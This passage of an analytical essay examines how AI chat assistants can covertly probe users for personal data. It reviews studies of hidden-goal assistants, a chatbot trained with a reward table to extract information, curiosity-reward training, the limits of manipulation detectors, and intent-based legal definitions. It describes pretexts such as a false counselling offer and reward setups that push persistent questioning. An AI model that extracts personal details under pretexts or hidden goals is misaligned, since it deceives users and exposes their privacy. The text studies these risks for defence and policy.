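The first comment suggests that people miss probing partly because they can nearly always think of a good reason for the question. A study adviser could use a student's timetable, budget or health problems, and the student doesn't know which of these the advice depends on. Users will even come up with a reason for a question that doesn't fit. In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, a participant who was thinking of changing jobs mentioned awkward relations with coworkers, and the assistant asked for their name and age. The participant accepted that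 this might help with the coworkers, but complained because they wanted advice on applying for jobs and had expected questions about their skills.

Helping first can also make a question look like part of the service. Participants who disliked the questions generally said they would have preferred the assistant to deal with their main concern before any follow-up. Some people in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) became suspicious of a chatbot's intentions when sympathetic language seemed to replace real help. But helping first isn't enough to hide an irrelevant question. People were about as suspicious of the user-benefit assistants, which helped before they asked, as of the direct ones. The trial can't fully separate the two approaches, because 54.1 per cent of the direct assistants also dealt with the user's request first, without being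 told to.

Users also miss probing because each question asks for very little. Few people would mind telling a chatbot about a hobby, and if it asks about their job ten minutes later, they may not connect the two answers. The large Llama model's probing was easier to notice because it tended to ask several questions at once. Participants complained about the number of questions, and one suggested asking them one at a time. They rated this model as asking for too much, but not as riskier or less trustworthy than the smaller ones. An assistant that spread its questions out would be more polite and could still build the same profile of the user.

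Users may not want to keep track of all this themselves. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a panel beside the chat that kept a running count of an assistant's manipulative tactics. The 12 participants rarely used the panel and found the amount of information overwhelming. They preferred a small label under the message. The panel tracked manipulation rather than personal information, but users might well ignore a running list of their disclosures too.

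### Paid participants, short chats and older models

Zhan and colleagues accepted only people who had completed at least 500 tasks on Prolific. People on Prolific are used to answering questions about themselves, and participants may have trusted the assistant because they trusted the researchers. Both could have made them more open than usual. But many gave the assistant false answers about details Prolific already had on record, so they didn't treat it as just another survey. The students in *Power of Words* may have been more careful than most people, since the researchers had told them beforehand that talking to chatbots could reveal private information. The students later confirmed that they had used genuine details, but the researchers did not check.

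Both studies used short conversations, and people's habits may change with longer use. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which followed people's use of ChatGPT over time, found that users revealed personal information in more than 35 per cent of turns when they treated it as a companion, compared with 18 to 20 per cent when they used it as an adviser or assistant. Regular users might become suspicious of repeated personal questions, or might get used to them. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show which is more common.

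The models were also weak by current standards. Mistral 7B usually asked for personal information in the first two or three exchanges, then tended to drift into only answering questions. The large Llama model collected more personal information than either small model without seeming riskier. This is some reason to expect probing by newer models to be harder to spot, although three models are weak evidence of a trend.

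### Hidden goals in newer experiments

The closest experiments from 2026 test assistants with hidden goals, but they measure what people come to believe rather than what they disclose, and they do not repeat either study. Smith and colleagues had 488 people ask for advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. About half saw a warning after the third reply and labels on the manipulative messages. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the assistant's goal than those of people who saw no labels.

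This suggests that people miss things that a label can point out. It doesn't show that the labels made people better at telling good advice from bad, because both groups had the manipulative assistant. People might distrust an honest assistant just as much if its messages carried the same labels. A third group with an honest assistant and false labels would have tested this.

The labels were also unusually accurate, because they came from the assistant's own record of the tactic it had chosen. Two of the researchers had first tried to label 100 replies from the text alone. They agreed only moderately (kappa 0.35 to 0.49), and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs (0.01 to 0.11). In the earlier trial, the researcher and the program had reached 0.82 when picking out personal information. The tasks are different, but the gap fits the idea that it's easier to see what a user has revealed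 than why the assistant asked. Ordinary users have a harder job than the two researchers did, because they are busy with their own problem and don't know there is anything to look for.

How many people notice also depends on how well the assistant hides its goal. An early version was so pushy that the 12 testers often recognised the manipulation on their own, and Smith and colleagues made it subtler for the main study. The same is true of probing. The direct and reciprocal assistants had the same purpose, but people reacted to them very differently.

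*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the subject of personal information. In its experiment with 1,035 people, one of the possible hidden goals was to extract data and weaken the user's privacy. But when a user asked whether companies can be trusted with personal data, the researchers measured whether the conversation changed the user's belief that companies generally act in users' best interests. They did not measure what the user disclosed. An assistant that strengthened this belief might make its later questions seem more acceptable, though the experiment didn't test that.

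Shen and colleagues also tried four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. The scores did not correlate with how much people's beliefs had changed. How manipulative a conversation looks may therefore not indicate how much it affects beliefs.

### What complaints and ratings can show

Complaints are a fairly good guide to whether questions are irrelevant, abrupt or too frequent. If many users of a travel site say that its assistant keeps asking about their families, the operator should look at those conversations. It may find that the assistant was instructed to collect family details, or that it has no hidden purpose and is just bad at booking hotels.

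We can learn much less from a lack of complaints. The reciprocal assistants had the same purpose as the direct ones and asked for personal information about as often, but a site that relied on reports of discomfort would have found nothing wrong with them. Ratings of relevance, justification and trust would not have helped much either, because the reciprocal and benign assistants scored so similarly. Even checking for false answers would mostly have caught the direct and user-benefit versions.

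People may also notice the effects of probing and blame something else. In *Power of Words*, a common criticism was that the chatbot wandered off the subject or gave irrelevant answers. An assistant that keeps steering the conversation towards someone's finances will also wander off the subject, but a user who has no reason to suspect a hidden goal may just think the assistant isn't very good. A user who complained to the operator would then report poor quality without mentioning privacy.

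It is more useful to ask users what they think the assistant was trying to achieve. Smith and colleagues asked this before revealing the hidden goal, but planned to use the answers only for exploratory analysis. Researchers could ask the same question of people who had used either a probing assistant or an honest one that asked as many questions. If both groups gave the same answers, users' impressions would not help tell the two assistants apart.

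## When is a friendly question more than friendliness?

People can reveal personal information when they answer a friendly question, even if the person asking only wants to make conversation. A taxi driver who asks a passenger about her holiday may also learn that she is divorced, has a bad back and will be away again in August. An AI assistant's rapport-building questions work in much the same way, though a company may be keeping the answers.

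### Why people answer

One reason people answer personal questions is that when someone confides in us, we tend to feel we owe them a confidence in return. Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, tested whether a computer could have the same effect. Using only text on a screen, the computer asked questions that went from casual to very intimate. In one version, it gave some information about itself before each question. *Disclosure decisions* (Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example in which the computer says that it can run at up to 266 MHz, but rarely reaches its full potential because most people don't use programs that need such speeds. It then asks, "What has been your biggest disappointment in life?" People revealed more to this version than to one that only asked the questions.

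Few of them probably believed that the computer was disappointed. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed a series of experiments and concluded that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly. One of those rules is to share something personal when someone else does, and people can follow it out of habit without thinking that the machine has feelings.

The order of the questions also matters. Moon argued that easy questions prepare people for harder ones, as usually happens in friendships. But in a later experiment by other researchers, people admitted more when the most intrusive questions came first, perhaps because everything afterwards seemed mild. Themistocleous and colleagues tested this again with 1,276 people, who each received one of 27 versions of an online questionnaire with 18 questions on subjects such as drug use, sexual preferences and medical conditions.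 People revealed more when the invasive questions came late.

People also revealed more when the questionnaire gave a reason for asking. For example, a questionnaire might mention that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year, then ask when the person last went. A reason like this helps people decide whether to answer, but a false one could get them to reveal just as much.

People also say more when the listener seems to take in what they have said. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) reviews earlier experiments on this. In one, people gave better answers to a chatbot that used active listening (acknowledging or summing up what they had just said) than to one that gave generic replies. In others, small talk increased both rapport and disclosure.

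### More talk, but not always more facts

A three-week experiment in Japan shows what friendliness adds over time. A chatbot asked 47 university students about their mood and their day, then made small talk with two of the three groups. With one it kept to general remarks, and with the other it shared deeper thoughts and feelings, which it said came from a human counsellor's experience. Every other day it asked all the students the same sensitive questions, such as whether anyone had ever abused them. It shared nothing about itself while asking them, and students could skip any question without penalty, so the way it asked couldn't explain differences in their answers.

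The students who had small talk described significantly more feelings than those who had none, and those who had heard the deeper confidences wrote the longest answers. The difference in feelings was small in the first week and widened during the second, so it might not have shown up in a single short chat. But the three groups did not differ significantly in how much factual information they gave about themselves, which two raters scored separately from feelings. The students without small talk also talked less with the chatbot each day, so familiarity may explain some of the difference in feelings.

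Other experiments found similar limits. In *Knowing me, knowing you* (2001), people who had first received personal information about the experimenter wrote significantly more about themselves in answer to six questions, but their answers were not significantly more intimate. In Kang and Gratch's *Exploring users' social responses to computer counseling interviewers' behavior* (2014), 171 people talked to a computer interviewer in a simulated counselling session. They revealed more when the interviewer had realistic gestures and said a lot about itself, but the increase was in moderately intimate information.

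The subject of the conversation also matters. In *Dialoging Resonance* (2021), users shared deeper confidences when a chatbot did, and this reciprocity was stronger in conversations about COVID-19 than in those about films.

Friendliness seems better at getting people to talk than at getting them to reveal their most private facts. But an operator may not need those facts, because people who talk longer mention more ordinary details, which can add up to a profile.

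### The case for friendly questions

An assistant that makes no small talk can seem cold. Most of the students who used one felt they were talking to a stranger. One compared it to answering a survey every day, and another found the chatbot a little impolite because it just moved on to the next question.

Personal questions may not matter much to someone buying a washing machine, but they matter a great deal to someone who opens a companion app at midnight because his wife has left him. He wants someone to ask how he is sleeping and whether he has told his parents, so an assistant that gives him five tips for coping with divorce and asks nothing isn't giving him what he came for. Similarly, a coaching client may have hired her coach to ask about the things she avoids thinking about.

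Friendliness can also make the help more accurate. In *Self-Disclosing Chatbot*, Park, Park and Seo built a chatbot that shares its own worries before asking students about theirs, and compared it with one that used the same questionnaire but shared nothing. The self-disclosing chatbot's assessments of stress agreed more closely with a standard stress inventory (0.94 against 0.86, counting scores within one point as agreement). Its users also named the causes of their stress more concretely and made more practical plans for coping with it.

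That result looks different from the operator's side. A student who says "I owe my landlord £900 and he wants it by Friday" can get better advice than one who only says "I'm worried about money", but has also revealed information that a payday lender would pay for.

### The case against

The main worry is that warmth makes people less careful. In the Japanese experiment, a student who had heard the chatbot's deeper self-disclosures felt obliged to answer its questions seriously. Another knew that researchers might read the answers but felt safe because only the chatbot was in the conversation. The review in *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* also describes people who disclosed more to a chatbot than to a human because they believed a machine would handle the information more securely, although the people who run the machine may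 also have access to it.

A friendly assistant may pose the most risk to the people who benefit most from it. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, users revealed personal information most often when they treated the chatbot as a companion. A lonely person has more reason to keep talking and fewer people to ask whether that's a good idea.

The exchange is also unequal. When two friends swap secrets, each has something to lose if the other gossips. A chatbot loses nothing by revealing something about itself, and what it reveals may be invented, while the user's reply can stay on a server for years. Kang and Gratch had their interviewer talk about itself as a computer program, partly to avoid the controversy over giving machines made-up human life stories. This is more honest, but the chatbot still has nothing to lose by sharing.

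People can reveal too much even when the interviewer has no hidden purpose. Li, Xiao and Li (2026), in *Disclose with Care*, had a chatbot interview 188 people about using AI in job interviews, a subject that some might find embarrassing. They instructed the chatbot in its system prompt to "elicit a concrete personal story", because people's actual experiences make better data than general opinions. The stories included names, places and employers that the research didn't need.

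Li and colleagues let some participants edit their answers afterwards, with an AI system pointing out identifying details. This significantly reduced those details compared with leaving the answers alone, with no significant loss of relevance or clarity. People who edited without this help sometimes added new personal information.

This suggests that the cases for and against friendly questions conflict less than they seem to. The case for them is mostly about what it's like to be asked, while much of the case against them is about what happens to the answers. A companion app could ask a man about his divorce without storing his wife's name or where he works. But it would have to remember something, because a companion that later asked him whether he was married would be worse than no companion.

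### One weekend, two conversations

Suppose Tom opens a chatbot on Monday evening, and it asks, "How was your weekend?" He says it wasn't great because he was working. The chatbot says it's sorry to hear that and asks what happened. Tom explains that a colleague has left and he is covering her night shifts at the hospital. So far, a sympathetic chatbot and a probing one could have sent the same messages.

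A reader can first tell the versions apart at the chatbot's third message. Both versions begin it with "Nights on top of your own week sounds exhausting." The sympathetic chatbot then asks, "Have you managed to get any sleep?", while the probing chatbot asks, "Which hospital is it?"

Tom tells the probing chatbot that he works at one of the big hospitals in town. The chatbot replies that some hospitals offer staff free counselling, and that it could check whether his does if it knew which one it was. He says he works at St Mary's. The chatbot says it hopes his week gets easier and never mentions counselling again.

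The third message differs between the two versions, but that doesn't prove the chatbot is probing. A neighbour might ask which hospital it was simply because they were curious. The next two messages are stronger evidence because the chatbot presses Tom for the name, gives a reason for wanting it, and then doesn't use it for that purpose.

The two chatbots would have been harder to tell apart if Tom had said at the start that he was covering nights at St Mary's. The probing one would not have needed to ask. It could have asked about his sleep instead, as the sympathetic one did, and the two transcripts would have been identical. Only the operator's records would have shown that one chatbot had added his employer to a profile.

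### Signs that help, and where they fail

A question may be probing even if it follows naturally from what the user has just said, as "Which hospital is it?" does after Tom's remark about night shifts. Friendly questions, such as "How was your weekend?", often follow from nothing the user said. A friend might also change the subject out of concern, for instance to ask a widower who has been talking about football whether he has eaten today. Even an awkward change of subject may have an ordinary explanation. In *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users*, Ive, Yadav and colleagues (2024) gave their chatbot a fixed list of small-talk questions, and sticking to the list occasionally made the conversation disjointed.

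We can learn more from how an assistant reacts to a vague answer or a refusal. Tom's "one of the big ones in town" was a polite way of not answering, and a friend would probably have stopped asking. But an honest assistant sometimes has to ask again, for example when a woman says she is "sort of" safe from a violent partner. The chatbot built by Li and colleagues also asked follow-up questions until a second AI system judged that it had covered the required points, although participants could skip any question.

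A probing assistant can also accept every refusal politely and ask about something else. If it asks thirty questions and the user declines ten, it still has twenty answers. People may also refuse less often when speaking. In *I Almost Fell in Love with a Machine* (2019), an assistant asked people questions designed to create closeness, and they skipped more of the invasive ones when typing than when speaking. An operator who sees few refusals on a voice assistant can't assume that users are happy with its questions.

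Questions that seek a precise fact, such as a name or a date, deserve more suspicion than questions about feelings, because a precise fact is easy to store and to match with other records. But ordinary small talk is full of precise facts. One of the questions Ive and colleagues used was "What is the name of your pet?" This is a friendly thing to ask someone who has just mentioned a dog, but many websites use the same question to verify identity during account recovery, and people often use a pet's name as a password. An assistant can also get precise facts without asking for them. If it says "Tell me about the worst day you've had at work", most people will mention their job, their boss and perhaps their employer in the story they tell.

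When an assistant returns to a subject days later, it helps to consider whether the user was willing to discuss it. Tom had complained about his night shifts, so he would probably be pleased that the chatbot remembered and asked, "Did the night shifts get any better?" "Which hospital did you say it was?" asks again for something he chose not to say. Returning to an unanswered question is suspicious in a casual chat, but it can be the right thing for a coach to do. A client who wants to stop gambling may need the coach to ask every week how much he has lost, especially if he keeps changing the subject.

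The operator's use of the answers is the most direct evidence of probing, but users can rarely see it. Storing an answer isn't enough to show probing, because ChatGPT's memory saves details that users never asked it to save, and a companion has to remember something. It is stronger evidence if the answer leaves the conversation it came from, for example if Tom's employer turns up in a list that the operator sells to recruiters. Deleting the answers doesn't rule out probing, because an operator could use Tom's remark about night shifts to show him an advert for sleeping pills a minute later, then erase the whole conversation.

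## Should intent define illegitimate probing?

The intent definition classifies a question by why the assistant asks it. Under this definition, a chatbot that asks about Tom's weekend to choose adverts for him is probing, but a companion app that asks so it can check on him later is not.

### The case for intent

"Deliberate" ordinarily means "on purpose". A hotel clerk who asks a guest whether she needs a cot will learn that she has a baby, but he hasn't pried. If another clerk asks the same question because a nappy company pays him for the names of new parents, he learns the same fact, but the guest would object only to his asking. A definition that ignores the clerk's purpose leaves out what she objects to.

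Intent also explains what is wrong with a pretext. When the chatbot told Tom that it could check whether his hospital offered free counselling, he decided that counselling was worth naming his employer for. But the chatbot asked for the name to put it in a profile, so Tom based his decision on the wrong purpose. Smith and colleagues draw a similar line between persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, and manipulation, which often hides the influencer's aim. The pretext would have wronged Tom even if he had refused to answer. The intent definition covers that case, but the outcome definition doesn't, because he would have revealed nothing.

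The definition is also fair to people who build clumsy assistants. Suppose a travel company copies its booking form into a chatbot, and the chatbot then asks all users for their nationality before answering even a question about the weather. The company should fix this annoyance, but it isn't collecting nationalities for some other use. If every awkward question counted as illegitimate probing, operators might stop their assistants from asking useful ones too.

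### Whose intent counts

The clerk decides to ask, asks, and uses the answer himself. With an assistant, different parties can carry out these steps, so the relevant intent could be the operator's, the developer's or the model's.

The operator's intent may be written in the system prompt, as it was when Zhan and colleagues told their assistants to act as investigators building a profile. The developer's intent is less direct, because training shapes a model by rewarding some behaviours and penalising others. A developer that rewards long conversations might end up with a model that asks personal questions, because people who talk about themselves stay longer. We can attribute a goal to the model itself only from how it behaves.

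The model's intent can differ from the operator's. A model that follows the instruction "Always ask who is travelling, and save the answer" may be trying only to help, while the travel site sells the answers. If only the model's intent counted, the site could escape blame by keeping the model ignorant. A company could also avoid a test based only on the operator's written instructions, by training the model to ask the questions and leaving them out of the system prompt. Two research projects show how this kind of training can work, one to benefit a business and one to benefit the user.

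### A chatbot trained to ask for the business

*Towards Proactive Information Probing* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, April 2026) describes PROCHATIP, a customer service chatbot that collects information for the company running it. In the paper's opening example, a user asks a chatbot why the price of iron ore is still rising. The chatbot answers, remarks that he seems to follow the market, and asks whether he has been tracking inventory levels. He says there is a serious backlog, information that a commodity exchange could use to set its own prices.

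PROCHATIP consists of two models. Before each reply, a small model reads the conversation and the item of information the business wants, and decides whether to probe or wait. A larger model then writes the reply. If the small model decides to wait, the larger one just answers the user. If it decides to probe, the larger one must answer, add a linking sentence giving a reason for the next question, and then ask for the information.

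The small model first learned from 600 invented conversations based on eight rules, such as asking questions when the user seems willing to widen the topic and holding back after a refusal. It then practised on simulated users instructed to refuse in certain cases, for example if the chatbot interrupted them or kept repeating itself. It earned or lost points for each decision.

| Decision | Circumstances | Points |
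|---|---|---|
| Probe | The user gives the information | +2.0 |
| Probe | The user refuses | −1.0 |
| Probe | The question gets nowhere, without a refusal | −0.2 |
| Wait | The user has just refused | +1.5 |
| Wait | The last probe got nowhere | +0.3 |
| Wait | The chatbot also waited last time | −2.0 |

This scoring strongly favours asking. The chatbot loses two points for waiting twice in a row but only one for a refusal, so after waiting one turn, it scores better by asking a question the user is certain to reject than by waiting again. A chatbot that repeatedly asked, was refused and waited one turn would gain about half a point per cycle without learning anything.

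The trained chatbot was not quite that persistent. In one published conversation, it asked twice, was refused both times, and then only answered questions for the remaining six turns. In another, it waited two turns after a refusal before trying again.

With GPT-4o mini writing the replies, PROCHATIP obtained the information in 87.4 per cent of conversations with simulated users. An ordinary chatbot with no instruction to probe never did. But the best comparison chatbot that was instructed to probe succeeded in 85.8 per cent, so better timing hardly raised the success rate. It mainly reduced resistance from users, who refused or ignored 24.6 per cent of PROCHATIP's probes, compared with 50.3 per cent of the other chatbot's. The gain in success rate was larger with a weaker model, Qwen3 8B (74.1 against 61.3 per cent).

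Huang and colleagues also report higher user satisfaction, but they calculated it from the share of probes that users rejected and a score for how smoothly the questions fitted the conversation, not from users' own ratings. Only six people tried the chatbot, playing customers with questions that the researchers had supplied. PROCHATIP did best with them too, but we can't tell from such a test how real customers would react. Probing also interfered with helping users in one test. With the newer GPT-5.2, PROCHATIP obtained the information in 92.1 per cent of simulated conversations but answered only 76.4 per cent of the users' own questions, while one of the comparison chatbots answered 99.8 per cent.

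PROCHATIP sought only business information. The researchers took it from questions on company finances and gave users the answers in advance. They strongly condemn using such chatbots to collect private data. But the points don't depend on the subject, and an operator could replace "inventory levels" with "household income" without changing anything in the table. Real people would probably refuse more often, though the study can't show by how much.

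The linking sentence comes close to being a pretext. In the conversation where PROCHATIP waited and tried again, its target was a company's total commercial mortgages. When the user asked how the company's investments fitted its strategy, PROCHATIP replied that the mortgage figures would help to show this and asked for them. The user supplied figures for three years. The figures may well have been relevant, but the researchers had chosen this target before the conversation began, so PROCHATIP would have looked for a chance to ask about mortgages whatever the user wanted to know.

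### A chatbot rewarded for curiosity

In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (April 2025), Wan, Wu and colleagues trained a model to find out about users so that it could help them better. The model played a teacher who didn't know whether each simulated student preferred listening to lectures and stories or doing hands-on activities.

After each exchange, another model read the conversation and estimated how likely the student was to be of each type. The teacher's curiosity reward was the rise in the probability of the correct type:

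reward = p(after) − p(before)

If the teacher asks how the student likes to learn, and the answer raises the probability of the correct type from 0.5 to 0.8, the teacher earns a reward of 0.3. Asking again earns little because there is less left to learn. The teacher also receives an ordinary reward for conversation quality.

In theory, the extra reward shouldn't make the teacher pry more than the lesson requires. Wan and colleagues rely on a mathematical result that adding a reward of this general form leaves the best possible strategy unchanged. They hypothesize that the extra reward may also make that strategy easier to learn. But a real training run may stop well short of the best possible strategy, and the result does not apply to what the model does then.

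Wan and colleagues had another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, compare pairs of conversations. It judged the curious teacher better at personalising than a teacher trained without the curiosity reward in 75 per cent of comparisons, but better on overall quality in only 40 per cent. A version that used the logarithm of the probability scored 74 per cent on personalising and 57.5 per cent on overall quality. The students were simulated and differed in one known preference, which makes curiosity look easier and safer than it would be with real people. The researchers also designed a harder task about exercise advice, in which each user had 20 attributes and only five affected the right recommendation, but they report results on it only for a scripted adviser, not for a model trained to be curious.

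Small changes to the reward led to worse questioning, which nobody had wanted. When the researchers rewarded the teacher for how accurate the estimate was at every turn, instead of for improvements, it dragged conversations out because each extra turn earned more reward. When they rewarded it for making the estimate more certain, correct or not, it sometimes tried to make the student look like one type. In one such conversation, the teacher insisted on hands-on activities even though the student had said he preferred stories.

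Training rewards PROCHATIP for getting a fact for a business and the curious teacher for understanding its student better. Both kinds of training make an assistant ask more questions, and both can produce a transcript in which the assistant helps a little and then asks a friendly question. A curiosity reward also doesn't have to serve the user, since an advertiser could keep the same formula and replace the student's learning style with whether someone is likely to buy a car this year. To judge the developer's intent, we therefore need to know who will use what the assistant learns, as well as what the training rewarded.

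### Advertising as a motive

Advertising gives operators a reason to want more answers from users, because they can match adverts more closely to users they know more about. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) note that ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot have both recently introduced adverts. They typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and recorded where each website sent data. Seventeen sent data to at least one outside company, and 12 contacted advertising services. Fifteen passed on the conversation's web address or another identifier for it. Three sent readable parts of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets website owners replay what visitors did.

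Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai were the three chatbots that contacted no outside company. Their owners could still have a commercial interest in the answers, since Google and Meta run huge advertising businesses of their own. Gemini, for example, put words from the conversation into the web page's title and sent the title to Google Analytics.

This is good evidence that personal information can leave a chatbot's website in ways users wouldn't expect, but not that chatbots ask more questions to sell adverts. Jazlan and colleagues sent one message to each chatbot and studied what happened to it, not what the chatbot asked next. A motive can justify a closer look at an assistant's questions, but it isn't enough to single out an operator, because almost every commercial operator could profit from knowing its customers better.

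### A test for intent

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent in a way that can apply to a person, a company or an AI system. In its example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends the growth. More generally, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

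Suppose the shopping assistant asks a man how much he can spend on a washing machine. His answer can help the assistant draw up a suitable shortlist and add a clue about his income to an advertising profile. Suppose also that the shortlist is worth 5 to the company, and that asking reduces that by 1 because it takes time and may annoy him. The table shows what the company gains by asking, and what it would gain by not asking if it were guaranteed one or both results anyway.

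| Value of the profile | Asking | Not asking, shortlist guaranteed | Not asking, profile guaranteed | Not asking, both guaranteed | What the company intends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 | Shortlist |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | Shortlist |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 8 | Both |

If the profile is worth nothing, the company would have no reason to ask once the shortlist was guaranteed, so it intends only the shortlist. If the profile is worth 3, asking is worth 7, so the company would still have a reason to ask unless both results were guaranteed. Ward and colleagues extend their definition to cases like this, where an agent has several reasons to act. They count as intended every outcome in the smallest set that, if guaranteed, would remove the need to act. The company therefore intends both results, and the question is both task-relevant and deliberate probing.

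The middle row is a less comfortable case, because the company gains something from the profile, but not enough to justify asking for that alone. The shortlist fully explains the question, so the profile counts as a side effect, even if the company keeps and sells it. With these values, the profile is intended only if it is worth more than the cost of asking. Asking through a chatbot costs very little, so many profiles would pass that test, but a company could still collect a great deal that it doesn't "intend" to.

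Some legal rules avoid this result by also counting indirect intent, which covers side effects that a person knows are almost certain. Ward and colleagues describe a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy a neighbour's car. He directly intends only to burn down the garage, but under the wider rule he also intends to destroy the car. That rule would be far too broad for questions, because it would make nearly every useful one illegitimate. For example, a hotel that asks whether a guest needs a cot is almost certain to learn about her baby, so it would count as intending to learn this.

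The definition also suggests an experiment in which researchers guarantee an outcome and see whether the system behaves differently. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It dropped the hints when the user mentioned a banana first, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead.

Another example from Ward and colleagues shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Perhaps GPT-4 hadn't recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or perhaps it had, but naming the explosive made it put avoiding harm ahead of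 being helpful. In that case, it may have intended to teach him after all.

The budget question has a similar problem. If we tell the assistant that the man's income is already on file, it may stop asking because the profile is complete, or because it can now use the file to choose a machine. To find out which, we would have to complete the profile without letting the assistant see it, and users don't have that kind of control over the assistant.

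Intent also depends on what an agent believes. An assistant can't intend to supply advertisers if it doesn't know that they receive the answers it saves. In such cases it makes more sense to consider whether the company would still tell the assistant to ask who is travelling if its marketing department already knew. This test treats the assistant as the company's tool and avoids having to decide whether a language model has intentions.

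### Questions that nobody planned

Sometimes no person planned the questions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses the same problem with manipulation, which a system may learn from its training data or from users' approval without its designers wanting it to. The paper separates a system's incentives from its intent. A system has an incentive to do something if doing so would increase its reward in training, but it may never learn to act on that incentive. PROCHATIP had an incentive to keep asking after every refusal, but in one conversation it stopped asking.

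Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to separate accidents from systematic patterns. A chatbot that asks one user about her salary for no apparent reason may have done so by chance. It looks much more like it has a plan if it finds a way to bring up salary with thousands of users and changes its approach when they avoid the subject.

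They find problems with both including intent in a definition and leaving it out. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent or how much of it is enough. But if the definition leaves intent out, a harmful accident would count as manipulation. They also insist that describing a system as having intent doesn't excuse its designers, who remain responsible for making it safe.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that current AI agents don't have intentions in the way humans do, so a law that required intent might leave nobody liable for what these systems do. They prefer to judge conduct by objective standards, regardless of what anyone intended, and they regard the people who design, deploy and use AI as "the real parties in interest". An objective standard for a travel chatbot might compare its questions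 with those a careful travel agent would ask. If the chatbot's questions went much further, the company would be responsible, whether or not anyone had planned them.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to talk about intent. They point to experiments in which AI agents held on to goals and developed strategies, and propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, without making the system a legal person. These factors could help if a model persistently sought personal information when neither the operator nor the developer had asked it to. Whether the model's behaviour is called intentional matters less for ordinary probing, because a company usually chose the instructions, the training or the use of the answers.

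### How the law treats intent

Laws against manipulation often give intent some weight without making it decisive. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of" materially distorting someone's behaviour. Because of the word "or", a regulator who shows that a system distorted behaviour doesn't have to prove that anyone aimed to do so. According to the Act's preamble, a company also need not have intended significant harm. But purpose still matters to some extent, since the ban refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques.

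The ban covers only techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Tom might not have named his hospital without the false offer of counselling, but it would be hard to show significant harm if he only saw a few more adverts. The case would be stronger if a chatbot used the same trick to get bank details from someone with dementia.

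This part of the Act has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are a non-binding guide to interpreting it. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that each case needs its own assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as highly fragmented and says fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

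California's privacy regulations take a similar approach to dark patterns. An interface is a dark pattern if it has the effect of substantially subverting or impairing a user's choice. The company's intent is a factor but isn't decisive. A company that didn't mean to mislead anyone can still break the rule if it learns about the effect and does nothing.

This rule is also limited to how businesses obtain consent and handle privacy requests, such as a request to stop selling someone's data. It could apply to a chatbot that pesters a user until she agrees to let the company share her conversations. It would be much harder to apply to "Which hospital is it?", because that question doesn't ask Tom to consent to anything.

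Laws in other areas differ on whether they require intent. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. They also report that most American laws on deceptive trading don't require proof of intent, although courts still treat intent as key evidence. A regulator could handle probing the same way, acting without proof of a hidden purpose but imposing a heavier penalty when there is proof.

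### Where intent falls short

Intent is better for deciding whom to blame than for deciding which questions to stop. When the interview chatbot built by Li and colleagues collected unnecessary names and employers, nobody was trying to build profiles, so nothing it did was illegitimate under the intent definition. But the names would be just as exposed if someone stole the transcripts. The same problem arises when a shop tells its assistant to "get to know the customer" and finds a year later that it has a database of divorces and illnesses. The assistant should be changed, even though it would be unfair to call the shop a spy.

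The definition also makes it easy to deny wrongdoing. A company can say that it asks about income "to personalise your experience", which could mean choosing a washing machine, choosing adverts or both. It can keep its instructions vague, or buy a model that already asks a lot of questions and never ask why. It can also collect answers with innocent intentions and later find a new use for them. To object to the later use, we need a rule about what companies may do with answers, whatever they intended when they collected them.

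Even when a company did have a hidden purpose, the proof is often outside the conversation. It may be in the system prompt, the training rewards, a contract with an advertiser or an email between two managers. A regulator with legal powers might obtain these, but Tom can't, and neither can a program that reads only transcripts. Some conversations contain clues, such as the offer of counselling that the chatbot never mentioned again, but others contain none, as when Tom names his hospital without being asked. A detector that sees only the transcript must then classify a company that sells his details the same way as one that doesn't, so under the intent definition it will be wrong about one of them.

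## Should necessity define illegitimate probing?

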